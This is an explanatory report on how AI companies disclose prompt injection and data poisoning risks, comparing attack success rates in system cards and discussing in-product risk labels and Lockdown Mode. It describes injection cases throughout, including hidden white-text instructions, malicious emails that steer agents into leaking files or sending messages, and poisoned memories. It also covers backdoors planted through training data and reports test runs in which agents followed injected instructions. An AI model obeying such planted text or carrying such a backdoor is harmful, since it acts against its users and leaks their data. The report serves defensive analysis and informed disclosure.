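# What AI Providers Should Disclose to Users About Prompt Injection and Data Poisoning

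## How prompt injection and data poisoning work, and who can be told about them

Prompt injection is an attack on products that run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and assistants. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them against the wishes of the user or the developer. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the training data to make the model misbehave in a way the attacker chose. The person harmed by either attack may have done nothing careless and may see nothing wrong on the screen. What they can do about it depends largely on what the provider, the company that offers the model or the product, has made public.

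A user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page of hotel reviews to which somebody has added a paragraph in white text on a white background. The paragraph contains an instruction to leave out the complaints and recommend the hotel. The user cannot see it, but the assistant can because it works from the page's underlying text, where colour makes no difference. The assistant leaves out the complaints and recommends the hotel in its usual confident tone, and the user books a room.

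People have tried this trick in real court filings. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) describes a claimant in Connecticut who hid white text in his filings, asking any AI reviewer to agree with him and to treat an earlier ruling as a mistake. He lost his electronic filing privileges, although the court said it did not use AI to review filings. In Brazil, lawyers put a similar instruction in a petition, and the court's AI system flagged and blocked it.

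### Why a model follows text it should only read

Before the model produces a word, the assistant's software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and the text of the web page into one sequence. The software puts markers around each part to label its source, and providers train their models to obey the developer and the user while treating web pages and files as information only. The model then predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far, including the markers. The markers influence the prediction, but no separate mechanism stops a sentence on the web page from influencing it the way a user's request would.

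Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that a passage's style counted for more than its label. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to detect the trace that each label leaves in a model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals anyone can inspect. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct labels, 83% with all labels removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabelled as the user's words.

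The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent (an AI system that uses tools, for example to browse or send email) leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% when it measured the most. This kind of classifier needs access to a model's internals, so applying the result to closed commercial products is an inference, though a reasonable one.

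An agent with access to email or files can do more damage than the bad booking in the hotel example. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the company's AI browser, describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks for a summary of unread emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward tax documents to a stranger. The post also shows an attack that OpenAI's automated testing discovered. When the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across a malicious email in the inbox, treats it as an instruction, and sends the user's resignation to the CEO instead of writing the reply.

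Security specialists use the word "surface" for any place where an attack can enter. A browser agent has many surfaces, including attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and forum posts.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The word "injection" covers attacks with different victims. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and tries to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to extract a confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts the instruction in a web page, an email or a file, and the user is often the victim. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model break its rules, for instance to obtain content that the provider forbids. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a roughly similar taxonomy and classifies jailbreaks as one type of attack by the main user.

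Other sources use these terms more loosely. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats jailbreaking as a possible goal of prompt injection, since a hidden instruction on a web page can itself contain jailbreak wording. The March 2026 version of *AI Insights*, UK government guidance, defines jailbreaks as attacks on the model's internal workings and injections as attacks on its output. Readers of a provider's security claims therefore have to check which attack the provider means, because good resistance to jailbreaks is no evidence that an assistant will ignore instructions in a stranger's email.

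*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect attack. Most earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user typing the prompt. The paper lists what a third party could use the attack for, from theft of personal data and fraud to false summaries and disruption, and tests examples of each. Some tests used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page the user had open in Edge. Invisible text on the page steered its answers. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but its filter did not catch such text when it came from a page.

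Other tests used mock applications the team built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The applications had simulated email, an address book and a memory. In one test, the assistant read a malicious email and forwarded it to the user's contacts, much as a computer worm spreads.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their evidence. They showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often. Their attempts to steer a code-completion tool were much less effective in larger programs. They planted nothing on the public web, to avoid harming anyone. They reported the problem to OpenAI and Microsoft and then published, partly so that users could learn about the risk and act on it.

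### Why the NCSC expects injection to remain

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. Software sends commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into such a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can read or change the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

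In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against treating the two attacks as alike. It argues that the fix for SQL injection works because databases treat commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Defences that mark some text as "data" therefore rely on a distinction the model doesn't itself make, so prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection largely has.

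David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, proposes another comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a component with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is confusable by nature, so developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit what they can achieve. If a model calls tools, he says, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He likes the rule that while a model reads text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. Under that rule, an assistant would have no access to sensitive tools while reading email from strangers. He also warns buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

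Nine months earlier, NIST had made the comparison he rejects, calling the mixing of data and instructions a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. Both trace the weakness to this mixing, and NIST also concedes that current defences do not give full protection and advises developers to plan for successful attacks when designing systems. They disagree about whether the history of SQL injection gives grounds for hope. Two weeks after the post, OpenAI took a position close to the NCSC's, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

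None of this is proof, and David C hedges with "a good chance" and "may never". His argument is also about the model, so the product around it could still impose fixed limits. But the argument does mean that a provider cannot truthfully announce that it has fixed prompt injection, only narrower things, such as that it has closed one route of attack or that an agent cannot send money without approval.

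### How poison gets into a model

Attackers can poison data at each stage of training. In pretraining, much of the text a model learns from comes from the public web. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) may need 11 trillion tokens of text, far more than any team could read. An attacker only has to publish something that the provider will collect. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired address can change what the next downloader receives.

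Next, in fine-tuning, the provider or a company adapting the model to its own work trains it further on a much smaller set of example answers. Planted examples can teach the model to comply with requests it should refuse. The model is then trained on user feedback, in which people rate or compare answers, to push it toward the answers they prefer. Projects that recruit many raters may include someone hostile.

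An attacker may poison data so that the model gives false or useless answers about a single topic. The attacker may also install a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass standard tests, as Natanzi and Tang note. NIST reports research in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning and additional safety training. The attacker also does not need to control much of the data. Anthropic and its research partners later planted a working backdoor with about 250 documents.

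A careful user can avoid a suspicious web page but not a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model itself and reaches every product that uses the model.

### Poisoned search results and poisoned memory

Two further attacks are also called "poisoning", although they don't change the trained model. Many assistants search the web or a company's files when a user asks a question and add what they find to the model's input, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can plant a document that this search is likely to return. The document may contain hidden instructions, which makes it an indirect prompt injection, or false information that the model repeats. Everyone whose question brings up the document is exposed until the operator removes it from the collection.

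Memory poisoning targets what an assistant saves about one user between conversations. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, threat-intelligence specialist David Kasabji says an ordinary injection usually stops working when the conversation ends, while a false memory may come back weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the principle in 2023 with a mock assistant. It stored part of a malicious instruction in its notes, behaved normally after a restart, and followed the instruction again once the user asked it to read the notes. Kasabji says security researchers have so far demonstrated the technique more than criminals have, though companies have already used "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant preferences in their own favour.

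These differences determine what a useful notice would contain. If a memory is poisoned, the provider would tell the user to look through their saved memories and delete the false one. If a document is poisoned, the notice would mostly be for whoever runs the search collection. If a model is poisoned, the provider may have to retrain or withdraw it, and the user can only wait or switch.

### Four kinds of disclosure and four audiences

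Providers make these risks public in four main ways. The first is to publish test results, usually in a system card, the document released with a new model that reports its tests and risks. The typical figure is an attack success rate, the share of test attacks that worked. These figures soon go out of date because, as *AI Insights* points out, tests and safeguards rarely carry over completely from one model version to the next.

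Product warnings are the notices and help pages that users see in or around a product. OpenAI's post on its browser ends with this kind of advice, telling users to keep the agent signed out of websites it does not need, read each confirmation request before approving it, and give the agent narrow tasks instead of telling it to handle their inbox as it sees fit.

A security advisory is a public notice about one flaw, listing the affected versions and what users should do. Most advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, which combines a year and a serial number so that people can confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Many software companies can assign these identifiers to flaws in their own products. Advisories often include a CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of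 9.0 or above are critical. The basic score reflects how an attacker reaches the product, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much the flaw harms the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data, but not whether anyone has used the flaw.

This process is much better suited to a defect with clear limits, such as a specific path through a specific product from an incoming email to a leaked file, than to a model's general tendency to follow stray instructions. Greshake and colleagues called it a "grey area" whether their discovery counted as a new vulnerability in the classical sense.

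An incident notice reports that an attack took place and whom it affected, not merely that one could happen. *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), a machine-generated entry in the OECD's AI monitor, classes OpenAI's December statement as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible, rather than an incident.

These disclosures have four audiences: ordinary users, deployers (organisations that use a provider's model or product in their own work or service), security researchers and regulators. The same document is much more useful to some of them than to others.

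| Audience | Test results | Product warnings | Advisories on single flaws | Incident notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Compare two products, if the tests match | Sign out of accounts, narrow the task, decline a request | Update the app, or check past activity if the provider has already made the repair | Change passwords, check sent mail, delete false memories |
| Deployers | Choose a product and decide which tools to connect | Set safer defaults and train staff | Install the fix, switch off a feature, search the logs | Trace affected customers and warn them |
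| Security researchers | Repeat the tests and challenge the method | Compare the warning with what the product does | Test the repair and look for the same flaw elsewhere | Learn which attacks occur outside laboratories |
| Regulators | Ask for the evidence behind a safety claim | Judge whether the wording misleads | Track how long repairs take | Investigate and require remedies |

Attackers read all of it too, which is the usual reason for holding back an advisory's technical detail until a repair is in place.

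Deployers benefit most from advisories, and they may have to act before a fix exists. *AI Insights* tells them to monitor providers' updates constantly and warns that language models do not get the overnight patches people expect of other software. Until a fix arrives, a deployer can disconnect an email tool or require a human to approve each message, provided the advisory identifies the tool at risk.

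Warnings to ordinary users raise a question of fairness. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to spot a scam but only OpenAI can repair its agent. Greshake and colleagues had similarly argued that nobody can expect users to watch every step an assistant takes in the background. The criticism is right about who can repair the flaw, but advice to limit an agent's access is still useful, because an agent with no access to a user's bank account cannot move money from it, whatever the agent reads. A warning that only asks people to "be careful" does not give them that protection.

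## Prompt injection test results in system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish attack success rates for prompt injection in their system cards. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 range from 0% in a coding environment to 78.6% for an agent operating a computer screen without safeguards, after 200 attempts. Quoting only one of these rates could mislead readers about how vulnerable the model is.

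### How a test produces a rate

Testers give the agent an ordinary task, such as sorting an inbox or repairing some code, and the tools to do it. They plant an instruction in the material the agent will read, choosing one whose result they can check, such as sending a particular file to a stranger. They run the agent and see whether it sent the file. Then they repeat the test with other wordings and tasks, and calculate how often the attack succeeded.

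Attack success rates depend heavily on who or what writes the attacks. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on its GPT-5.1 model in an internal copy of an existing test arena for indirect prompt injection. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. If OpenAI had published only the human result, GPT-5.1 would have looked much safer.

Some tests use adaptive attackers, which revise their attacks based on how the model responds. Others replay a list of known attacks. Replaying makes it easy to compare models, but a provider can train a model to resist every attack on the list, and real attackers can write new ones.

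Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the extension's older safeguards, and 1.4% with the improved ones. For three other Claude models, the improved safeguards reduced the rate from between 12.0% and 13.8% to between 1.9% and 2.4%. All four models did better with the improved safeguards than any of them did without safeguards. For a company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models and adds no protections, the relevant figure is the one without safeguards.

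Testers also have to decide what to count. Anthropic's browser figures give the share of all attacks that succeeded. A tester could instead report the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 attempts succeeded, which can be far higher. A rate of 1.4% per attack could mean that one or two attempts succeeded in nearly every environment, or that many succeeded in a few environments and none in the rest. A user whose inbox resembles one of those few environments would want to know which was the case.

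### Anthropic's figures from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

Anthropic gives more detail about these choices than its competitors do. Two of its cards from this period first cover an outside benchmark for tool-using agents, then tests with adaptive attackers on coding, computer use and browser use. The discussion takes up about seven pages in one card and eight in the other.

The outside benchmark comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that develops automated attack tools and tests of AI systems. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks the benchmark classes as very strong succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. They succeeded more often against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, at rates as high as 92%.

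Anthropic's 212-page system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, breaks down prompt injection results by surface, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared the results across surfaces. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. In a graphical interface, with the model set to reason at length before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attack had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

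Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the computer-use test may have had very few scenarios. If it had 14, the safeguards protected three more of them, which is encouraging but weak evidence of how they would perform elsewhere.

The next figure in the series, for Opus 4.8, is almost four times the 8.0% for Opus 4.5. VentureBeat reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments before safeguards were applied. The newer model could have been weaker, or Anthropic could have used a stronger attacker or harder environments, and readers can't tell which from the two percentages alone. GPT-Red's results show how large the effect of a better attacker can be.

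Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on four surfaces and ran a week-long bug bounty in which outside testers tried to attack the model live. Anthropic reported in the system card that coding results were worse than for Opus 4.7. Publishing a setback gives readers some reason to believe a provider's later claims of improvement.

Anthropic described its next model, Mythos 5, as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 against prompt injection, with the best result seen up to then on an external Gray Swan benchmark. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the largest gains in its agent safety tests were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus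 5.

Both browser tests used 129 environments, so Anthropic probably reused the same set. If it did, and if the safeguards were on in both tests or off in both, the fall from 31.5% to zero is a large improvement on that set. If the 31.5% was measured without safeguards and the zero with them, the comparison is much less informative, because the safeguards would account for some of the fall.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

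OpenAI's earlier disclosures were much shorter. For GPT-5.5, it gave a single score of 0.963 for connectors, which link an assistant to outside services such as email and files. Higher scores are better, and this one means that about 3.7% of the attacks worked. VentureBeat said that figure was the whole disclosure and warned readers not to compare it directly with Anthropic's 31.5%. OpenAI had measured resistance to known attacks on connectors, while Anthropic's figure was the success rate of an attacker that adapted its attempts.

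A reader who made the comparison anyway would conclude that GPT-5.5 was more than eight times as safe as Opus 4.8, which the two tests do not support. The format could also cause confusion, though less seriously, because someone used to Anthropic's tables could read 0.963 as a failure rate of 96.3%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a related model, has little room to explain any of this, since its section on prompt injection begins on page 6 and its chapter on health begins on page 7.

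OpenAI then began to report more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes the GPT-5.6 card after OpenAI updated it on 3 August 2026. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two models in the family. The indirect figures matter far more to an ordinary user, because in a direct attack the user is the attacker.

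The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reports results from the same tests on a newer model. The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Resistance to direct attacks reached 99.99%. The starting figure of 96.23% is almost identical to GPT-5.5's connector score, but the two come from different tests.

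OpenAI also dropped the connector test and a test for search and function-calling because recent models had "saturated" them, meaning that their scores were too close to perfect to distinguish one model from another. Saturation is a sensible reason to stop relying on a test, but dropping the connector test means readers cannot compare its scores for GPT-5.5 and Astra. A provider could avoid this by running the old test one last time alongside its replacement.

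OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, an outside firm, to test models against 1,810 attacks from the firm's 2026 arenas for indirect prompt injection. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and their aims included stealing or destroying data and making unauthorised payments. With safeguards enabled, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding against Astra at least once within 15 attempts, averaged across the behaviours they tried to produce. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%.

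OpenAI put another test of indirect prompt injection in the card's alignment chapter, so a reader who turned only to the prompt injection section would miss it. The test gave an agent a browsing task but no internet connection. The agent could reach a simulated message board, stored on its own machine, that was full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged in 27% and followed none of them.

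The GPT-5.6 Sol system card reports failure rates of 3.77%, 27.0% and 52%. Readers should not expect these rates to agree, because OpenAI repeatedly revised the message-board test to provoke bad behaviour and the Gray Swan figure allows 15 attempts. But a provider that wanted to reassure people could accurately quote OpenAI's 3.77% figure alone, and a critic could just as accurately quote only the 52%.

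Astra's gains also differ between tests. Successful indirect attacks by GPT-Red fell about eighteenfold from Sol to Astra, whereas the Gray Swan rate fell about threefold. The two rates count different things, which could account for part of the difference. Another likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra using an automated attacker of the same kind as GPT-Red, which should make Astra especially resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI addressed this problem by taking half of the attacks from an attacker that had supplied no training data, but it describes no such split for prompt injection. The Gray Swan figure is therefore the better guide for users to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

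### Google, Meta and xAI

Google treats prompt injection as a problem to mitigate and says less about how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat found that Google's Gemini 3 documents described stronger resistance but gave no number, and that Meta's card gave none either. Prompt injection is also outside the scope of Google's separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers four areas of severe risk (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation) and includes an exploratory look at misalignment.

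Six months earlier, however, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) had announced a white paper on how the company had made Gemini 2.5 its most secure model family to date, focusing on indirect prompt injection. Someone choosing whether to connect Gemini 3 to their email could learn from that paper how Google thinks about the attack, but not how often it worked on Gemini 3. Some of the missing information came from a competitor's publicity. The Decoder published a chart of the Gray Swan results, credited to Anthropic, in which Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Opus 4.5.

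xAI organises its reporting around other dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses malicious use and loss of control, and adds tests of knowledge that could help with weapons, hacking or manipulation. In that scheme the user is a possible wrongdoer and the model a possible rebel. The user as a victim, attacked through a web page or an email, has no heading of their own.

| Model | Surface | Test | Attack success rate | Source |
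|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Tool use | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser | Anthropic's adaptive attacker | Per attack: 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with improved ones | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Adaptive attacker | 0% over 200 attempts without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Adaptive attacker | Without safeguards, 17.8% at one attempt and 78.6% by 200; with them, 57.1% by 200 | VentureBeat |
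| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser | Adaptive attacker, 129 environments | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% within 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | 3.7% (published as a score of 0.963) | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Content from third parties | GPT-Red | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
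| GPT-6 Astra | Content from third parties | GPT-Red | 0.21% on average | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tool use, computer use | Gray Swan, 1,810 collected attacks | 8.5% within 15 attempts, safeguards enabled | OpenAI |

The Gray Swan rows for Opus 5 and Astra come closest to being directly comparable. Both use Gray Swan's label for indirect prompt injection and allow 15 attempts, and Opus 5's 2.0% is well below Astra's 8.5%. A buyer could reasonably count that in Anthropic's favour if Gray Swan used the same attacks on both models and treated their safeguards alike. The Opus 4.5 results do not belong in this comparison because they appear to come from an older Gray Swan benchmark for tool use.

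Gray Swan is an outside tester, but the 1,810 attacks in its test were already in its collection before OpenAI launched Astra. The results show how the model handles existing attacks, whereas a determined attacker would write new ones with Astra in mind. Anthropic's adaptive tests measure that danger better, but Anthropic runs them itself. The most useful card would report an adaptive attack by an outside tester on the product with its normal safeguards. Anthropic's bug bounty for Opus 4.8 comes close to this.

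Newer models have already followed those in the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two models on 9 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra for 17 November, 75 days after the GPT-6 Astra card, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon for 18 November.

Providers also revise their system cards. OpenAI changed the Astra card on three dates in September, once to correct health scores that a misconfigured test had produced. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Anyone who quotes a rate should therefore give the model's full name and the date of the card. The Astra card's short chapter on training data does not mention poisoning.

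### Why a rate needs its number of attempts

The Gray Swan results for Opus 4.5 show how much a single-attempt figure can leave out. The published attack success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten, and 63% for a hundred. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^k, or about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

The formula gives too high a success rate because it assumes every scenario is equally vulnerable. If attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%, the average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7%, but extra attempts help the attacker only in the vulnerable scenarios. After a hundred attempts, the attacker has succeeded in nearly all of those scenarios, and the overall rate can't rise above 63%.

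| Attempts | Published rate | If all scenarios were equally vulnerable | If 37% of scenarios never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The fit is close, but three numbers are too few to prove that the scenarios divide this way. An attack might still succeed on the 500th attempt in some of the resistant 37%. The figures do rule out a uniform 4.7% risk across scenarios. Some uses of the agent were much more dangerous than average and others much less, and users would benefit from knowing which. Opus 4.6's computer-use results have the same pattern. If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, attacks would succeed in 86% of scenarios within ten attempts, yet without safeguards about a fifth of the scenarios apparently withstood all 200.

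By the same formula, Astra's 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt if all scenarios were equally vulnerable. Differences in vulnerability between scenarios lower the cumulative figure, so the true single-attempt average must have been at least that high. That is well above the 0.21% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red, so the larger number of attempts does not explain the whole difference between the two tests.

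The number of attempts that matters to a user depends on how the attacker reaches them. Somebody who plants an instruction in a review page may get only one chance when a particular shopper's agent visits. Somebody who can email an assistant can try as many times as they like, at almost no cost. An attacker who doesn't care whom they rob can try once on each of a thousand people. At a single-attempt success rate of 4.7%, about 47 of them would become victims, and each person's risk would still be 4.7%.

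These percentages measure how often attacks succeed once an agent encounters them, not how likely a given user is to suffer one. TechRepublic makes this point about OpenAI's figures, which measure successful attempts in test environments and not the probability of a breach in a working product. Every attempt in the tests is hostile by design, while most web pages and emails contain no attack.

### Whether Opus 5 solved browser injection

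The Decoder reported in a headline that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, which the article calls the biggest security flaw in AI agents. The evidence was that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. The claim contrasts with warnings from the NCSC and OpenAI that the problem may never be fully solved.

A result of zero sets an upper limit on the true success rate, but a looser one than it seems to. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all browser scenarios and testers picked 129 scenarios at random, the chance of seeing no successful attacks would be 0.977^129, or about 5%. Zero out of 129 therefore rules out a true rate above about 2.3% at 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 1%, which would produce the same result in more than a quarter of such tests. At that rate, if the agents of a million people each met one hostile page, about ten thousand attacks would succeed.

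Even the 2.3% limit holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks users will face. They can't be, because nobody has a list of all future attacks to sample from. Testers choose scenarios that they can think of, build and score automatically, while attackers look for the ones testers missed. Reusing the same scenarios makes this worse, because developers learn from each round of failures and can end up fixing the failures in the test environments more thoroughly than the underlying weakness.

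If Anthropic ran a comparable adaptive attacker on the same environments with the same protections, luck could not explain a drop in the attack success rate from 31.5% to zero. In that case, something about the agent must have improved, and people who use it are probably safer. That is good evidence of progress, but calling the problem "solved" is a claim about attacks that nobody has tried yet, which a fixed benchmark cannot test. Opus 5's Gray Swan result is also a reason for caution, since 2.0% of attacks still got through within 15 attempts.

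Even an agent that resisted every injection could leak data. OpenAI tested Astra on office tasks made deliberately hard by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.5% with the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for approval, and 4.3% without it. The rate in daily use should be lower because the test tasks were deliberately hard, but a user who read that prompt injection was solved would still have good reason to keep their tax documents out of the agent's reach.

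## Risk labels and warnings inside AI products

Few people read a system card before they connect an assistant to their email. They are more likely to see a warning on the settings screen, where they decide whether to turn a feature on. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (13 February 2026) announced a standard warning of this kind, the "Elevated Risk" label, along with Lockdown Mode, a setting that closes many of the routes by which an attacker could get private data out of ChatGPT.

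### Where the "Elevated Risk" label appears

OpenAI uses the label in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser, and its coding agent, Codex. These products already included guidance about riskier features. The label gives that guidance the same name and icon wherever it appears.

OpenAI's main example is the Codex settings screen for "Agent internet access". When a developer turns on access, the screen shows a highlighted warning about elevated security risks, next to controls for the sites Codex may reach and the kinds of request it may send. OpenAI says the screen also explains what changes, what risks may follow and when access is appropriate.

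OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the developer documentation for this feature, warns of prompt injection, theft of code or secrets, malware or vulnerable code, and material under a restrictive licence. OpenAI asks developers to allow only the sites and request types they need, and to review Codex's output and its log of what it did. Internet access is off by default while the agent works. The warning is a good one for its audience, because developers usually know which sites a project needs and can limit Codex to those.

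In Codex, the February announcement added a standard label to a warning that developers could already read. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", quoted the warning in *Codex agent internet access* (2025) on 3 June 2025, the day OpenAI launched the feature. He also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advising people to read about the risks carefully.

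OpenAI uses the same risk label for very different levels of danger. In *Agent approvals & security*, the label marks network access, which a developer can restrict to a few chosen sites. It also marks a mode that removes both the approval requests and the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent can access. OpenAI describes that mode as "not recommended", which is more informative than the label.

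The label also appears at the top of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, which describes a setting that lets ChatGPT read from and write to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. OpenAI calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" and intends it for developers who know how to configure and test these tools safely. By August 2026, however, users could add their own MCP servers without turning on developer mode. According to *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, they instead acknowledge a risk warning for each server. This is probably an improvement, because it is easier to decide whether to trust the people who run a server than whether to accept the risks of a whole mode.

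### What OpenAI does not publish about the label

OpenAI said in February that the label would cover a "short list" of existing features, but it has not published the list. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* gives only one example, internet access in Codex. Someone who wants to know whether Atlas's agent mode has the label must open Atlas to check. An IT manager who wants to switch off every labelled feature for employees must search the settings and documentation of three products.

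The help page doesn't indicate how large the risk is either. OpenAI says that the industry's defences do not yet fully deal with some of the risks a labelled feature brings. That would be true whether an attack worked one time in two or one time in ten thousand. It also describes the whole industry, while the user is deciding about one OpenAI product. OpenAI publishes attack success rates in its system cards but doesn't connect them to the label.

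The criteria for removing a label are similarly vague. In February OpenAI promised that it "will remove" a label once it determines that security advances have sufficiently mitigated the risks for general use. On the help page, OpenAI says only that it "may remove" the label once it determines that the risks are "reasonably mitigated". Neither version sets a threshold, names a test or gives anyone outside the company a role.

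This matters more because OpenAI has said that prompt injection will probably never go away entirely. If OpenAI ever removes a label for prompt injection, it will have decided that the remaining risk is acceptable, and users will need to know what risk it accepted. Astra's improved result on the Gray Swan test would be a good reason to reconsider a label, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether an 8.5% attack success rate is low enough.

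OpenAI does not appear to have announced the removal of any risk labels. The help page had almost the same text in June 2026 as in September, and neither version mentions a feature whose label was removed. If OpenAI removed a label without announcing it, users would see only that the warning had disappeared.

According to the help page, OpenAI offers labelled features on an "optional and early access basis", outside the standard warranties for its generally available services. The February announcement left this out. The label therefore marks a change in what OpenAI promises its customers as well as a security risk, but few people would guess that change from a shield with an exclamation mark. If removing the label would bring the warranties back, OpenAI also has a motive to keep it longer than the risk justifies.

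### How Lockdown Mode works

OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode in February on its plans for enterprises, universities, healthcare and teachers, where an administrator assigns it to chosen people. On 4 June 2026 the company began extending it to personal accounts and to small-business accounts that customers set up themselves. Willison noted that the personal accounts included free ones.

OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes when a user turns the setting on:

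- ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so results may be old or missing.
- It may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web.
- Agent mode and deep research, which carries out longer research tasks, stop working.
- Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace, cannot use the network.
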